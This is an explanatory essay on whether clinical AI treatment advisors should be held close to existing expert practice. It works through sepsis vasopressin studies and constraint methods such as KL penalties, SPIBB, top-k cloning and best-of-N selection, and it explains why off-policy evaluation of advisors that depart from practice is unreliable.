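# Should AI Advisors Be Constrained to Stay Close to Existing Expert Practice?

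## The question and the background it needs

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an action to a professional, who then decides what to do. In a hospital, software might read a patient's record and propose a drug dose, which the doctor can accept, change or ignore. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, call such systems assistive. Designers can let an advisor recommend whichever action it scores highest, or they can constrain its recommendations to stay near what experts already do. The constraint blocks some bad advice, but also some advice that is better than current practice. Much of the difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell the two apart in advance.

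### A patient in septic shock

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure triggered by infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, the circulation also fails and blood pressure drops. Treatment usually begins with intravenous fluid. The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. If blood pressure stays low, clinicians add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it by narrowing the blood vessels. They start with norepinephrine, and many add a second drug, vasopressin, when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

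Suppose a patient has had the usual fluids and is receiving norepinephrine at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Most clinicians would continue this treatment and watch the patient. The AI advisor recommends starting vasopressin now.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a real rule that behaves much like this. It derives a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then compares the rule with what clinicians did for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. Clinicians started vasopressin in 31% of those patients. The rule would have started it in 87%, and at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20, compared with 0.37 for clinicians). Clinicians started the drug in the same hour as the rule in only 338 patients, roughly 4% of those for whom the rule recommended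 it.

Such a gap has two possible explanations. The rule may have picked up a benefit that clinicians miss. This is biologically plausible, since patients in septic shock often have too little of their own vasopressin, and adding the drug spares them high doses of norepinephrine. Or the rule may be wrong because of confounding, which occurs when something that affects both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. For example, attentive teams may give vasopressin earlier and also get better results through the rest of their care, which would make the drug look more effective than it is.

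Until someone tests the rule on patients, both readings predict the same evidence. Patients whose care matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), but either a good rule or a bad rule with enough confounding would produce that result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to account for this result, an unrecorded factor would have to raise both the chance of matching the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%. That is not a very high threshold, given that their model included neither the source of the infection nor how soon clinicians dealt with that source. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, cautioned in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show reinforcement learning (the method behind the rule) to be better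 than clinicians at these decisions.

The clinician at the bedside is in no better position to judge. Some ways of treating sepsis lead to fewer deaths than others, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that the person deciding can't necessarily know which at the time. The outcome doesn't settle whether the decision was good either, since patients can survive bad decisions and die after good ones.

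A randomised trial can partly distinguish between the readings. In October 2026 the Italian health newspaper Quotidiano Sanità reported in *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) that a trial of 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals found no benefit from giving vasopressin earlier rather than later. Trials of this kind compare fixed strategies. In VASSPR, whose design the University of Aberdeen summarises, the lower-threshold strategy adds vasopressin once the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The learned rule weighs many measurements at once and has not had its own trial, so it might still be good at picking out which patients need the drug. But it departed from practice mostly by giving vasopressin to more people and sooner, and the trial result counts against that part. A hospital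 choosing in the spring of 2025 would have had the 0.81 figure but no such trial result.

### Three things people call expert practice

The phrase "expert practice" can mean what experts do, what written guidelines recommend, or what the best evidence supports. Strictly, it means what qualified experts actually do. The three can differ, so an advisor that stays close to one may be far from another.

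Clinicians' use of vasopressin depends a good deal on where they work. In the records that Kalimouttou and colleagues used, clinicians at a Boston hospital gave it to nearly half of their patients on norepinephrine, compared with 20% across 208 hospitals in a national database. Clinicians in the California hospitals typically started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those in a Pennsylvania group typically started it at 0.6.

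The guideline doesn't resolve this, because Prescott and colleagues suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are escalating but name no dose. Under the label "In our practice", they report that 85.1% of the panel's own members add vasopressin in that situation, and that the middle half of them start it at a norepinephrine dose between 0.2 and 0.5. The 85.1% is not directly comparable with the 31% above, since the first is a share of doctors facing a worsening patient and the second is a share of all patients on norepinephrine. The panel states that these reports of its members' practice are neither guidance nor endorsement. A doctor who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 would be fairly ordinary among the panelists but unusual in the national database, where three quarters of starts came at 0.35 or above.

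Clinicians don't always follow even a precise written rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) studied one intensive care unit whose protocol set the threshold for vasopressin use at 0.25. Clinicians followed the protocol for 63.2% of 155 patients.

Prescott and colleagues pooled nine trials with 1,439 patients and found that adding vasopressin probably reduces deaths compared with raising norepinephrine alone (relative risk 0.89, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.01 that just includes no effect). This finding gives some support for adding the drug but little help in deciding when to add it.

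Habli and colleagues give further reasons why best practice in sepsis is hard to define. Doctors set the general plan while nurses adjust it minute by minute, and the accepted treatment changes over the years. A designer usually has to work from hospital records, which mix all of this together.

### How a machine learns a treatment rule from records

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as a series of decisions, each followed by a score. It uses four main terms, and the vasopressin rule provides a simple example of each.

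The *state* is the description of the patient at a given moment. Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each hospital stay into hours and described each hour by 14 changing measurements, such as vital signs, laboratory results and organ support, along with fixed facts like age. The *action* is what the clinician can do next, here whether to start vasopressin. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action a in each state s, written π(a | s). If clinicians start vasopressin in 10 out of 100 similar patient-hours, their policy gives starting it a probability of 0.1 in that state. When researchers estimate this policy from records, they call it the *behaviour policy*.

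The *reward* is the score that follows each action. For the vasopressin rule it combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, in an organ failure score, in the norepinephrine dose and in lactate, a substance whose level in the blood tends to rise when the circulation is failing. The computer looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward in the first hour, r₂ in the second, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, as in the main analysis, a reward a day away counts for about 79% of an immediate one.

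Patients want to live, and to live well afterwards, but the records held nothing on how survivors fared in the long run. The measurable score, which rewards things like a good lactate reading, is therefore a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people want. The choice of stand-in strongly affected the results of Kalimouttou and colleagues, even though it has no bearing on how vasopressin works in the body. When they gave every component of the reward the same weight, their result was no longer statistically significant. When they lowered γ to 0.95, so that a reward a day away counted for only 29% as much as an immediate one, the apparent reduction in the odds of death shrank from 19% to 9%, with an interval that included no effect.

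*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) makes a similar comparison across whole policies. Policies based on outcome rewards favored more aggressive treatment, while the policy based on a reward derived from clinical notes favored gentler treatment. Clinicians mostly chose low-intensity treatment, even for severely ill patients. An advisor's recommendations can therefore differ greatly from practice because of how someone defined the reward, even when they reflect no discovery about sepsis.

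A program that plays a game can learn by trying a move and seeing what follows. Ethics mostly rules out trial and error on patients, as Weisenthal (2025) observes in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, so a medical program has to learn from what clinicians did. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), this is a problem because the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures. Habli and colleagues give an example from the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system. Electronic records miss some of the fluid that patients lose, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician can see already has too much.

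One way to avoid these problems is to ignore outcomes and train the computer to copy what clinicians did, which researchers call behaviour cloning. Designers can also combine the two aims by rewarding good outcomes and subtracting a penalty for distance from what clinicians did.

### The case for staying close and the case against

Clinicians have given the usual treatments to many patients and watched the results, so they have had many chances to notice if a common treatment did obvious harm. Their habits also reflect information that a designer can easily discard. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate passed 4 mmol/L, and all three were associated with worse odds of survival than the clinicians' own decisions. This comparison uses the same imperfect records, so the caution about confounding applies here too. Designers without trial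 evidence have some reason to start from existing practice, and *Medical world models* (2026) argues that clinical plausibility should limit any policy derived from a learned simulation of patients.

Advice close to existing practice is also easier to check. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for anyone advised by a machine, who must either work out their own answer, in which case the machine has added little, or accept the advice blindly. Staying close to practice partly eases this dilemma. A doctor can compare a familiar dose with experience in a few seconds, and accepting it without thought is roughly as risky as ordinary care. Such advice is probably easier to accept too, because the doctor can explain it to colleagues and the family, and advice can help a patient only if someone follows it.

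The case against starts from the fact that wide use is a weak test of whether a practice is best. A clinician who gives one dose never sees what would have happened after another. For example, clinicians have given the 30 mL/kg of fluid for years, yet Prescott and colleagues found no prospective trials comparing different initial volumes, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) rates the certainty of the evidence for it as low.

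Where trials exist, their results sometimes contradict usual practice. In one trial of patients aged 65 and over, those under usual care had an average blood pressure of 73 mm Hg, above the guideline's general target of 65. Prescott and colleagues pooled the trials in this age group, found that lower targets reduced deaths (relative risk 0.89, interval 0.81 to 0.98), and now suggest a target of 60 to 65. An advisor that copied the usual-care records would have kept aiming too high. Weisenthal argues more generally that if most clinicians don't know how to treat a disease, copying them reproduces the problem, because imitation doesn't take patients' outcomes into account.

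A treatment can have worthwhile benefits even if it doesn't save more lives. ARISE FLUIDS, an Australasian trial, compared a fluid-first approach to septic shock with one that used less fluid and earlier vasopressors. Survival at 90 days was similar, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*. But the rate of pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, was 0.6% with early vasopressors and 5.0% with more fluid, according to the abstract on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal. An advisor constrained to fluid-first care could not have recommended the approach with the lower rate.

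### What the answer depends on

Neither case wins everywhere, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a share p of an advisor's departures from practice are improvements, each worth a gain G, and the rest are errors, each costing a loss L. Clinicians carry out a share a of the improvements and a share b of the errors. The average value of a departure is then

p·a·G − (1 − p)·b·L

and a constraint that blocks all departures gives up the first term in order to be rid of the second.

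The better current practice is, the less there is to gain (G) and the more there is to lose (L). L also grows when an action takes effect immediately and cannot be undone, which is why *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* calls for stronger evidence in such cases. The quality of the AI's estimates determines p, and the gap between a and b measures how well the clinician filters advice.

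A made-up example shows how these interact. Suppose only 30% of departures are improvements, the rest do harm, and each gain or loss has a size of 1. If clinicians carry out 80% of both the good and the bad departures, the average effect is harmful (0.24 − 0.56 = −0.32). If they carry out 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad, the same advisor does some good on average (0.24 − 0.14 = +0.10). This calculation leaves out the time a clinician spends telling good departures from bad ones, and in septic shock there is little time.

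## How an advisor is held close to expert practice

To keep an advisor close to expert practice, a designer has to decide what counts as close and what should happen when a recommendation is too far away. One approach lowers a recommendation's score the further it is from what experts do. Another allows a departure only where enough patients have already received the recommended treatment. Simpler approaches shorten the list of treatments the advisor can choose from. These methods can give quite different advice for the same patient.

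Suppose that, in a set of records, clinicians gave patients in a certain clinical state the usual dose of a drug 70% of the time, a high dose 28% and a very high dose 2%. These shares are the behaviour policy and, in this example, also the reference policy. From the same records, a computer estimates the benefit of the three doses as 0, 1 and 3, in arbitrary units. An unconstrained advisor would recommend the very high dose every time.

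### Subtracting points for distance

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an advisor's policy π and a reference policy π_ref in state s, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ln[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

The divergence is calculated by taking, for each action, the logarithm of how many times more likely the advisor is to recommend it than clinicians are to choose it, and averaging those logarithms weighted by the advisor's probabilities. It is zero when the two policies match. In the example, an advisor that always recommended the usual dose would have a divergence of 0.36, compared with 1.27 for the high dose and 3.91 for the very high dose. The divergence is therefore small when the advisor narrows practice to its most common treatment, but large when it moves everyone to a rare one.

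The designer then looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the penalty strength. A larger β keeps the advisor closer. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

The advisor multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward. It then divides each product by Z, the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. When treatment runs over many hours, r is the estimated long-run total, net of later penalties, instead of a single score.

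Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the solution needs only algebra. For any policy π, the penalised score equals

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second lowers the score unless π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. Physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and control engineers derived it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

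When β is 1, the multipliers for the three doses are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.76 and 0.40, which add up to 1.86, so the very high dose has a probability of 0.40/1.86, or about 22%. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| | Usual dose | High dose | Very high dose | Expected benefit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
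| Practice | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.34 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 56% | 37% | 7% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| β = 1 | 38% | 41% | 22% | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 19% | 74% | 2.42 | 2.47 |

The policy is very sensitive to β. Halving β squares every multiplier, so going from 1 to 0.5 raises the factor on the very high dose from 20 to 403. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer doubles every reward, β has to double too to keep the policy the same, so comparing the β values of two systems with different rewards is a poor way to judge which is more tightly constrained.

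A clinician usually wants one recommendation, though, so the software might display only the most probable dose. In that case, loosening the penalty gradually makes the recommendation jump from one dose to the next. The advisor recommends the usual dose until β falls to about 1.09, then the high dose until β falls to about 0.76, and the very high dose below that.

A dose that clinicians never give keeps a probability of zero however good it looks, because zero times any multiplier is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about language models. The constraint therefore blocks untested doses, including any that would be a large improvement. But it does so only if their probability is exactly zero, and many statistical methods give unseen actions a tiny positive probability instead. Suppose the software assigns a never-used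 dose a probability of 0.00001 and wrongly estimates its benefit as 6. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is about 163,000, which gives this dose more than twice the weight of the usual one. A designer who wants to rule out unseen treatments should therefore do so explicitly.

The penalty also doesn't account for how much data each estimate is based on. The 2% in the example could be 2 patients out of 100 or 200 out of 10,000. Two patients who happened to do well are weak evidence of a benefit of 3, but the formula gives the dose the same 22% in either case.

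### Requiring enough records

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a method that does use the amount of data. The "baseline" is the existing policy, and "bootstrapping" here means falling back on it. The method, SPIBB for short, goes as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the records.
2. Choose a threshold N. An action with fewer than N records in a state lacks support there.
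3. Give each unsupported action exactly the probability that it has in practice.
4. Add up the practice probabilities of the supported actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.
5. Re-estimate the values, since the value of an action now depends on what the advisor would recommend later, and repeat from step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In the three-dose example with N set to 10, if there are 100 patients, only 2 received the very high dose, so the advisor keeps recommending it 2% of the time and recommends the high dose the other 98%. If there are 1,000 patients, 20 received the very high dose, which is more than N, so the advisor recommends it every time. SPIBB therefore restricts rare treatments when data are scarce, but does not penalize rarity once the count reaches N.

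Under step 3, an unsupported treatment keeps its share even when it looks bad. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of an unsupported action but never raise it. In their illustration, an unsupported action with the worst estimate falls from 0.1 to 0, while another with the best estimate stays at 0.2. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but their proof of safety covers only the original. A later paper, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), replaces the sharp cut-off with a limit on change that tightens as the estimates get less certain. In its experiments, this improved both safety and average performance.

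The proof says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the old one by no more than

(4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated improvement)

where V is the largest possible total reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount on later rewards. Quadrupling N halves the first term. This sounds reassuring, but the numbers are less so. The first experiment by Laroche and colleagues has 25 states, 4 actions, a γ of 0.95 and total rewards between 0 and 1. With N at 10 or 20 and δ at 0.05, the formula allows a loss of more than 100, which is no guarantee at all. The case for thresholds of this size therefore rests on experiments.

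That first experiment simulated an agent crossing a 5×5 grid. The existing policy scored 0.4, the best possible policy scored 0.6, and the researchers repeated the test 100,000 times with fresh data. Unconstrained learning improved on the existing policy on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The existing policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome made such an action look excellent. The SPIBB variant did better than the existing policy even in the worst 1% of runs.

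The results depended on how good the existing policy was. When Laroche and colleagues started other simulations from a poor policy, unconstrained learning did best on average performance and safety, while SPIBB was too cautious unless it had plenty of data. When they started from a very good policy, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs.

A minimum count protects against small samples but not against confounding. The proof assumes that the recorded state includes everything relevant to the outcome. If it doesn't, a thousand records can be as misleading as ten. For example, clinicians gave vasopressin so often in those records that a threshold of 10 or 20 would probably have let through most of the vasopressin rule's departures.

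Designers can also adjust the value estimates instead of constraining the policy directly. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that seldom appear in the records, so the action with the highest estimate tends to be a common one. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues applied this method to diabetes and sepsis treatment in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023). They warned that it can be too conservative when poor treatment choices outnumber good ones in the records, which can happen because of limited time, resources or experience. To correct for this, they resampled the records so that less common treatments made up more of the training data. They estimated that this gave better outcomes than either standard care or conservative Q-learning alone.

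### A study of children on heart-lung support

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, November 2026) tested a SPIBB-style constraint on real hospital records covering 78 children and more than 6,000 hours. ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body when the heart or lungs are failing. For each hour, the software could recommend raising, lowering or leaving alone each of four settings, such as the blood flow through the machine.

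No two children are in the same state, so the researchers sorted patient-hours into 100 groups of similar hours and counted the actions within each group. An average group had roughly 42 training hours spread across three actions. An N of 15 would require an action to make up more than a third of the hours in such a group. Broader groups would raise the counts but pool children who are less alike.

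The reward combined hourly changes in measurements such as blood pressure and lactate with a score for brain injury. The first abnormal neurological assessment carried a 5-point penalty. The researchers compared an unconstrained policy, a model that imitated clinicians, and the constrained policy at three thresholds. Disagreement is the share of hours in which the recommended action differed from what the clinician did.

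| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Constrained, N = 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Constrained, N = 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Constrained, N = 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A higher N brings the advisor closer to clinicians, as intended. Taken at face value, the figures also suggest that the best-supported departures add the most value. Compared with imitation, the constrained policy at N = 10 achieves 18% of the unconstrained policy's estimated gain in value, with only 8% of its added disagreement with clinicians. At N = 5, it achieves 31% of the gain with 23% of the added disagreement.

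There are good reasons to be cautious about the values in the table. The researchers estimated them from records of what clinicians did, a method called off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for the policy that departs most from clinicians' practice. The unconstrained policy's −0.18 is therefore the least trustworthy value. The sample is also small, and the researchers list unmeasured confounding as a limitation.

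The balance score rescales estimated value (V) and agreement with clinicians (A) to run from 0 to 1 across the policies tested, then takes their harmonic mean, 2VA/(V + A). It therefore penalizes disagreement by definition, so a policy that departed from practice only where clinicians were making mistakes would still lose points for every departure. The unconstrained policy has the highest estimated value in the table and the lowest balance score, but these figures don't show whether its departures would hurt children. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues acknowledge that neither their value estimates nor agreement with past clinicians establishes clinical safety.

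Raw disagreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how much clinicians differ among themselves. In the three-dose example, two clinicians picked at random would choose different doses 43% of the time. Even the advisor with the least possible disagreement, which always recommends the usual dose, would disagree with 30% of decisions. In the ECMO records, clinicians mostly left the settings alone from one hour to the next. This probably explains much of the imitation model's low score of 0.06, and an advisor that always recommended no change might score nearly as low.

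### Recommending only the most common treatments

A simpler method is to recommend whatever clinicians do most often. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2026) models clinicians' choices with a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups through a series of simple questions. The advisor then considers only the k most common treatments in the patient's group. With k = 1, it always recommends the most common one. With a larger k, it gives each of the k treatments a probability proportional to how often clinicians chose it in that group. An outcome-guided version picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in the group.

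Copying the majority could improve on clinicians because the records mix many clinicians' decisions, and the policy drops the less common ones. This helps if those decisions are mostly mistakes or quirks of individual doctors. But some may be sensible responses to something about the patient that the record omits, in which case dropping them does harm that the data may not show.

Matsson and colleagues tested this using data from 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. For sepsis, they scored survival as +100 and death as −100. Actual practice averaged 71.6, and recommending the single most common treatment scored an estimated 74.1, although the middle half of estimates from repeated splits of the data ranged from 66.8 to 82.9. The gain was clearer for arthritis, where the estimated score, based on disease activity, rose from −1.1 to 0.7, with the middle half of estimates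 between 0.4 and 0.8.

Using outcomes to choose among the top three treatments looked better still, at 85.3 for sepsis and 3.2 for arthritis. But few patients had received the recommended treatments throughout, so those estimates were based on the equivalent of about 7 sepsis patients and 17 arthritis patients, compared with about 64 and 406 for the single most common treatment.

These policies stay very close to practice as measured by KL divergence. In the example, dropping the very high dose and rescaling the probabilities of the other two gives a divergence of only 0.02. But the policies exclude every treatment outside the top k. When k is 3, they can't choose the fourth-ranked treatment, however many patients received it and however well they did. SPIBB would allow that treatment if there were enough records of it.

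### Choosing the best of several proposals

Another simple method starts with a model that imitates clinicians. The software draws a chosen number of proposals from this model, estimates the benefit of each and recommends the one with the highest estimate. With one proposal, the advisor only imitates clinicians, and drawing more proposals gives the estimates more influence.

With 16 proposals in the three-dose example, there is a 28% chance that the very high dose appears at least once, and the advisor recommends it whenever it appears. The chance that the advisor recommends the high dose is 72%, and the chance that it recommends the usual dose is 0.3%, since that happens only if all 16 proposals are the usual dose.

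The number of proposals limits how far the advisor can move. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that its KL divergence from the imitating model is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 1.84 for N = 16. Researchers had often treated this formula as the exact divergence, and Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper limit. With two equally likely options, for instance, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), while the formula grows without end. For the three doses with 16 proposals, the true figure is 1.39.

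Unlike the KL penalty, this method has the advantage of using only the ranking of the proposals, so an error in the estimates matters only if it changes the order. If the software overestimated the benefit of the very high dose as 30 instead of 3, a penalised advisor with β at 1 would recommend it practically every time, while the best-of-16 advisor would still recommend it 28% of the time. In general, drawing N proposals can raise a treatment's probability to at most N times what it was in the imitating model.

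In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. Their advisor drew 8 proposals from this model every four hours and used a separate model to rank them by estimated outcome. The 8 proposals contained 4.6 different treatments on average. On a scale where death is −1 and survival is +1, the researchers estimated a value of 0.88 for the advisor and 0.67 for clinicians in 500 patients, a difference of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). In a second hospital, the estimated difference was 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

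When Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with an ordinary numerical model that also imitated clinicians, selection again raised the estimated value. The gain seems to come from choosing among clinician-like proposals, whichever kind of model makes them.

For 8 proposals, the formula gives a divergence limit of about 1.2 per decision. Patients in the test had nearly ten decisions each, and divergence adds up over a stay, so the limit for a whole stay is closer to 12. An advisor can stay fairly near practice at every step and still recommend a course of treatment that clinicians would rarely give. As Pei and colleagues note, the limit measures distance from the imitating model. If that model is a poor copy of clinicians, staying close to it does not keep the advisor close to practice.

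### Why the comparison with language models is only partial

Much of the research on KL penalties concerns language models such as those behind chatbots. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective as above, expected reward minus β times KL divergence. The reference policy, however, is often an earlier version of the language model itself, one that has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet trained on the reward.

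The reasons for keeping an AI advisor close to an earlier version of a language model differ from the reasons for keeping it close to clinicians' practice. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the earlier model encodes fluency, a habit of following instructions and a sense of which answers are reasonable. Beirami and colleagues add that staying close to it preserves abilities the model already has. Clinicians' practice has a track record with patients. Experts may have written some of the example answers that a language model imitates, but an advisor's low divergence from the earlier model is no evidence that its medical advice resembles what doctors do.

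The mathematics does carry over, including the solution, the rule that zero stays at zero and the limit for best-of-N. So does one weakness of the penalty. Moving toward something already common adds little to the penalty, so a model can settle on a bad habit that the reference already contains. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this in language models, where training can collapse onto a few "shortcut" answers with little penalty. In those experiments, a very strong penalty kept training stable but also prevented improvement. A medical advisor could similarly come to recommend one common but mediocre treatment to everyone while its KL divergence stayed low.

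Other lessons from language models transfer badly. One reason for the penalty is that a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible word sequences, most of them nonsense. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without constraints often leads to incoherent output. An advisor that picks one of 25 dose combinations can pick a bad one, but it can't become incoherent in this way.

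Some developers leave out the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists two successful methods for training reasoning models without it, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several papers that report better performance without it. This is weak evidence for loosening the constraint on a medical advisor, because an unusual approach to a maths problem can be checked at once during training, while an unusual recommendation from an advisor trained on hospital records cannot.

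Developers can also replace the reference with a newer version of the model partway through training, which lets the model drift a long way in small steps. A hospital cannot do this, because its reference changes only when its clinicians change their practice.

These differences matter more as designers build medical advisors from language models. Pei and colleagues also tested their language model before training it on clinicians' decisions. Its estimated value was 0.18, compared with 0.67 for clinicians, and it also scored lower than them under a second estimation method. A penalty for departing from that model would have kept an advisor close to decisions that were apparently worse than ordinary care. A larger model scored much closer to clinicians and matched them on one of the two estimates.

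## Why recommendations far from practice are hard to evaluate

Pei and colleagues estimated a value of 0.88 for their sepsis advisor, but no patient in their data received its advice. The records cover only what clinicians did and how those patients fared. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how patients would have fared under the advisor's policy, and the estimate rapidly becomes less reliable as that policy diverges from practice.

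### Finding patients who match

One method looks for patients whose recorded treatment happens to be what the new policy would have recommended, and lets them stand in for everyone. Suppose the policy makes five recommendations per patient, and clinicians independently took the recommended action 30% of the time at each decision. The share of patients who match all the way through is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243

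or 0.24%, which is about 24 patients in 10,000.

Those 24 may not be typical, since clinicians choose treatments partly by how ill someone is. The method, called importance sampling, corrects for this by giving each patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy. If the new policy recommends a single action at each decision, a patient whose treatment differs from those recommendations even once has a weight of zero. Each of the 24 patients whose treatment matches fully has a weight of 1/0.3⁵, and so counts as about 412 patients.

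The table shows how many patients in 10,000 would match at different levels of agreement. The margins are 95% margins for a policy under which 20% of patients die.

| Agreement at each decision | Matches over 5 decisions | Margin on the death rate | Matches over 13 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | ±16 points | 0.002 |
| 60% | 778 | ±2.8 points | 13 |
| 90% | 5,905 | ±1.0 point | 2,542 |

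With a margin of 16 points, a policy that cut deaths to 15% would be hard to tell from one that raised them to 25%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points at 30% agreement would take about 632,000 patients. The column for 13 decisions is more realistic. In the sepsis data used in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), the average stay was 13 four-hour steps.

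One way to steady these estimates is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. This keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes in the data but introduces some bias. When Gottesman and colleagues tried the unweighted version on outcomes scored from −100 to +100, the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than that range. They see this as a reason to distrust the weighted version too, since it relies on the same few patients.

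A useful check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would provide as much information. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe use it in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* to show how a large gap between a learned policy and clinicians' behaviour limits what we can learn from importance sampling. The effective sample size can be tiny even when there are few decisions. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drug treatment after a stroke with only two decisions per patient, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the 44,894 patients, or about 94.

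### Predicting outcomes with a fitted model

The main alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, uses every patient. It trains a model Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward after action a in state s, assuming that the new policy makes all the later decisions. For each step in the records, the training target is

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the patient's next state and π(s′) is what the new policy would do there. The computer refits the model to these targets until the predictions settle down.

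In the next state, s′, the clinician may not have chosen the recommended action, π(s′). If few patients in that state received it, the prediction is mostly extrapolation, and any error carries back into the estimates for earlier steps.

These errors tend to make the new policy look better than it is, because it picks actions with high estimates. Suppose all 25 dose combinations are equally good, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 25 estimates will on average be about 20 points too high. Rare treatments have the largest errors, so they rank highest more often than they should. They can also rank lowest, but then the policy doesn't pick them and nobody notices the mistake.

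Fitting a separate model to evaluate the finished policy removes some of this bias. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the learning algorithms' own estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from separate models. But a separate model can't make up for a lack of patients who were treated as the policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues scored learned policies with a model of how patients' states change, and some of its estimates reached 70. By their calculation, a policy under which nobody died would score about 50, and reaching 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

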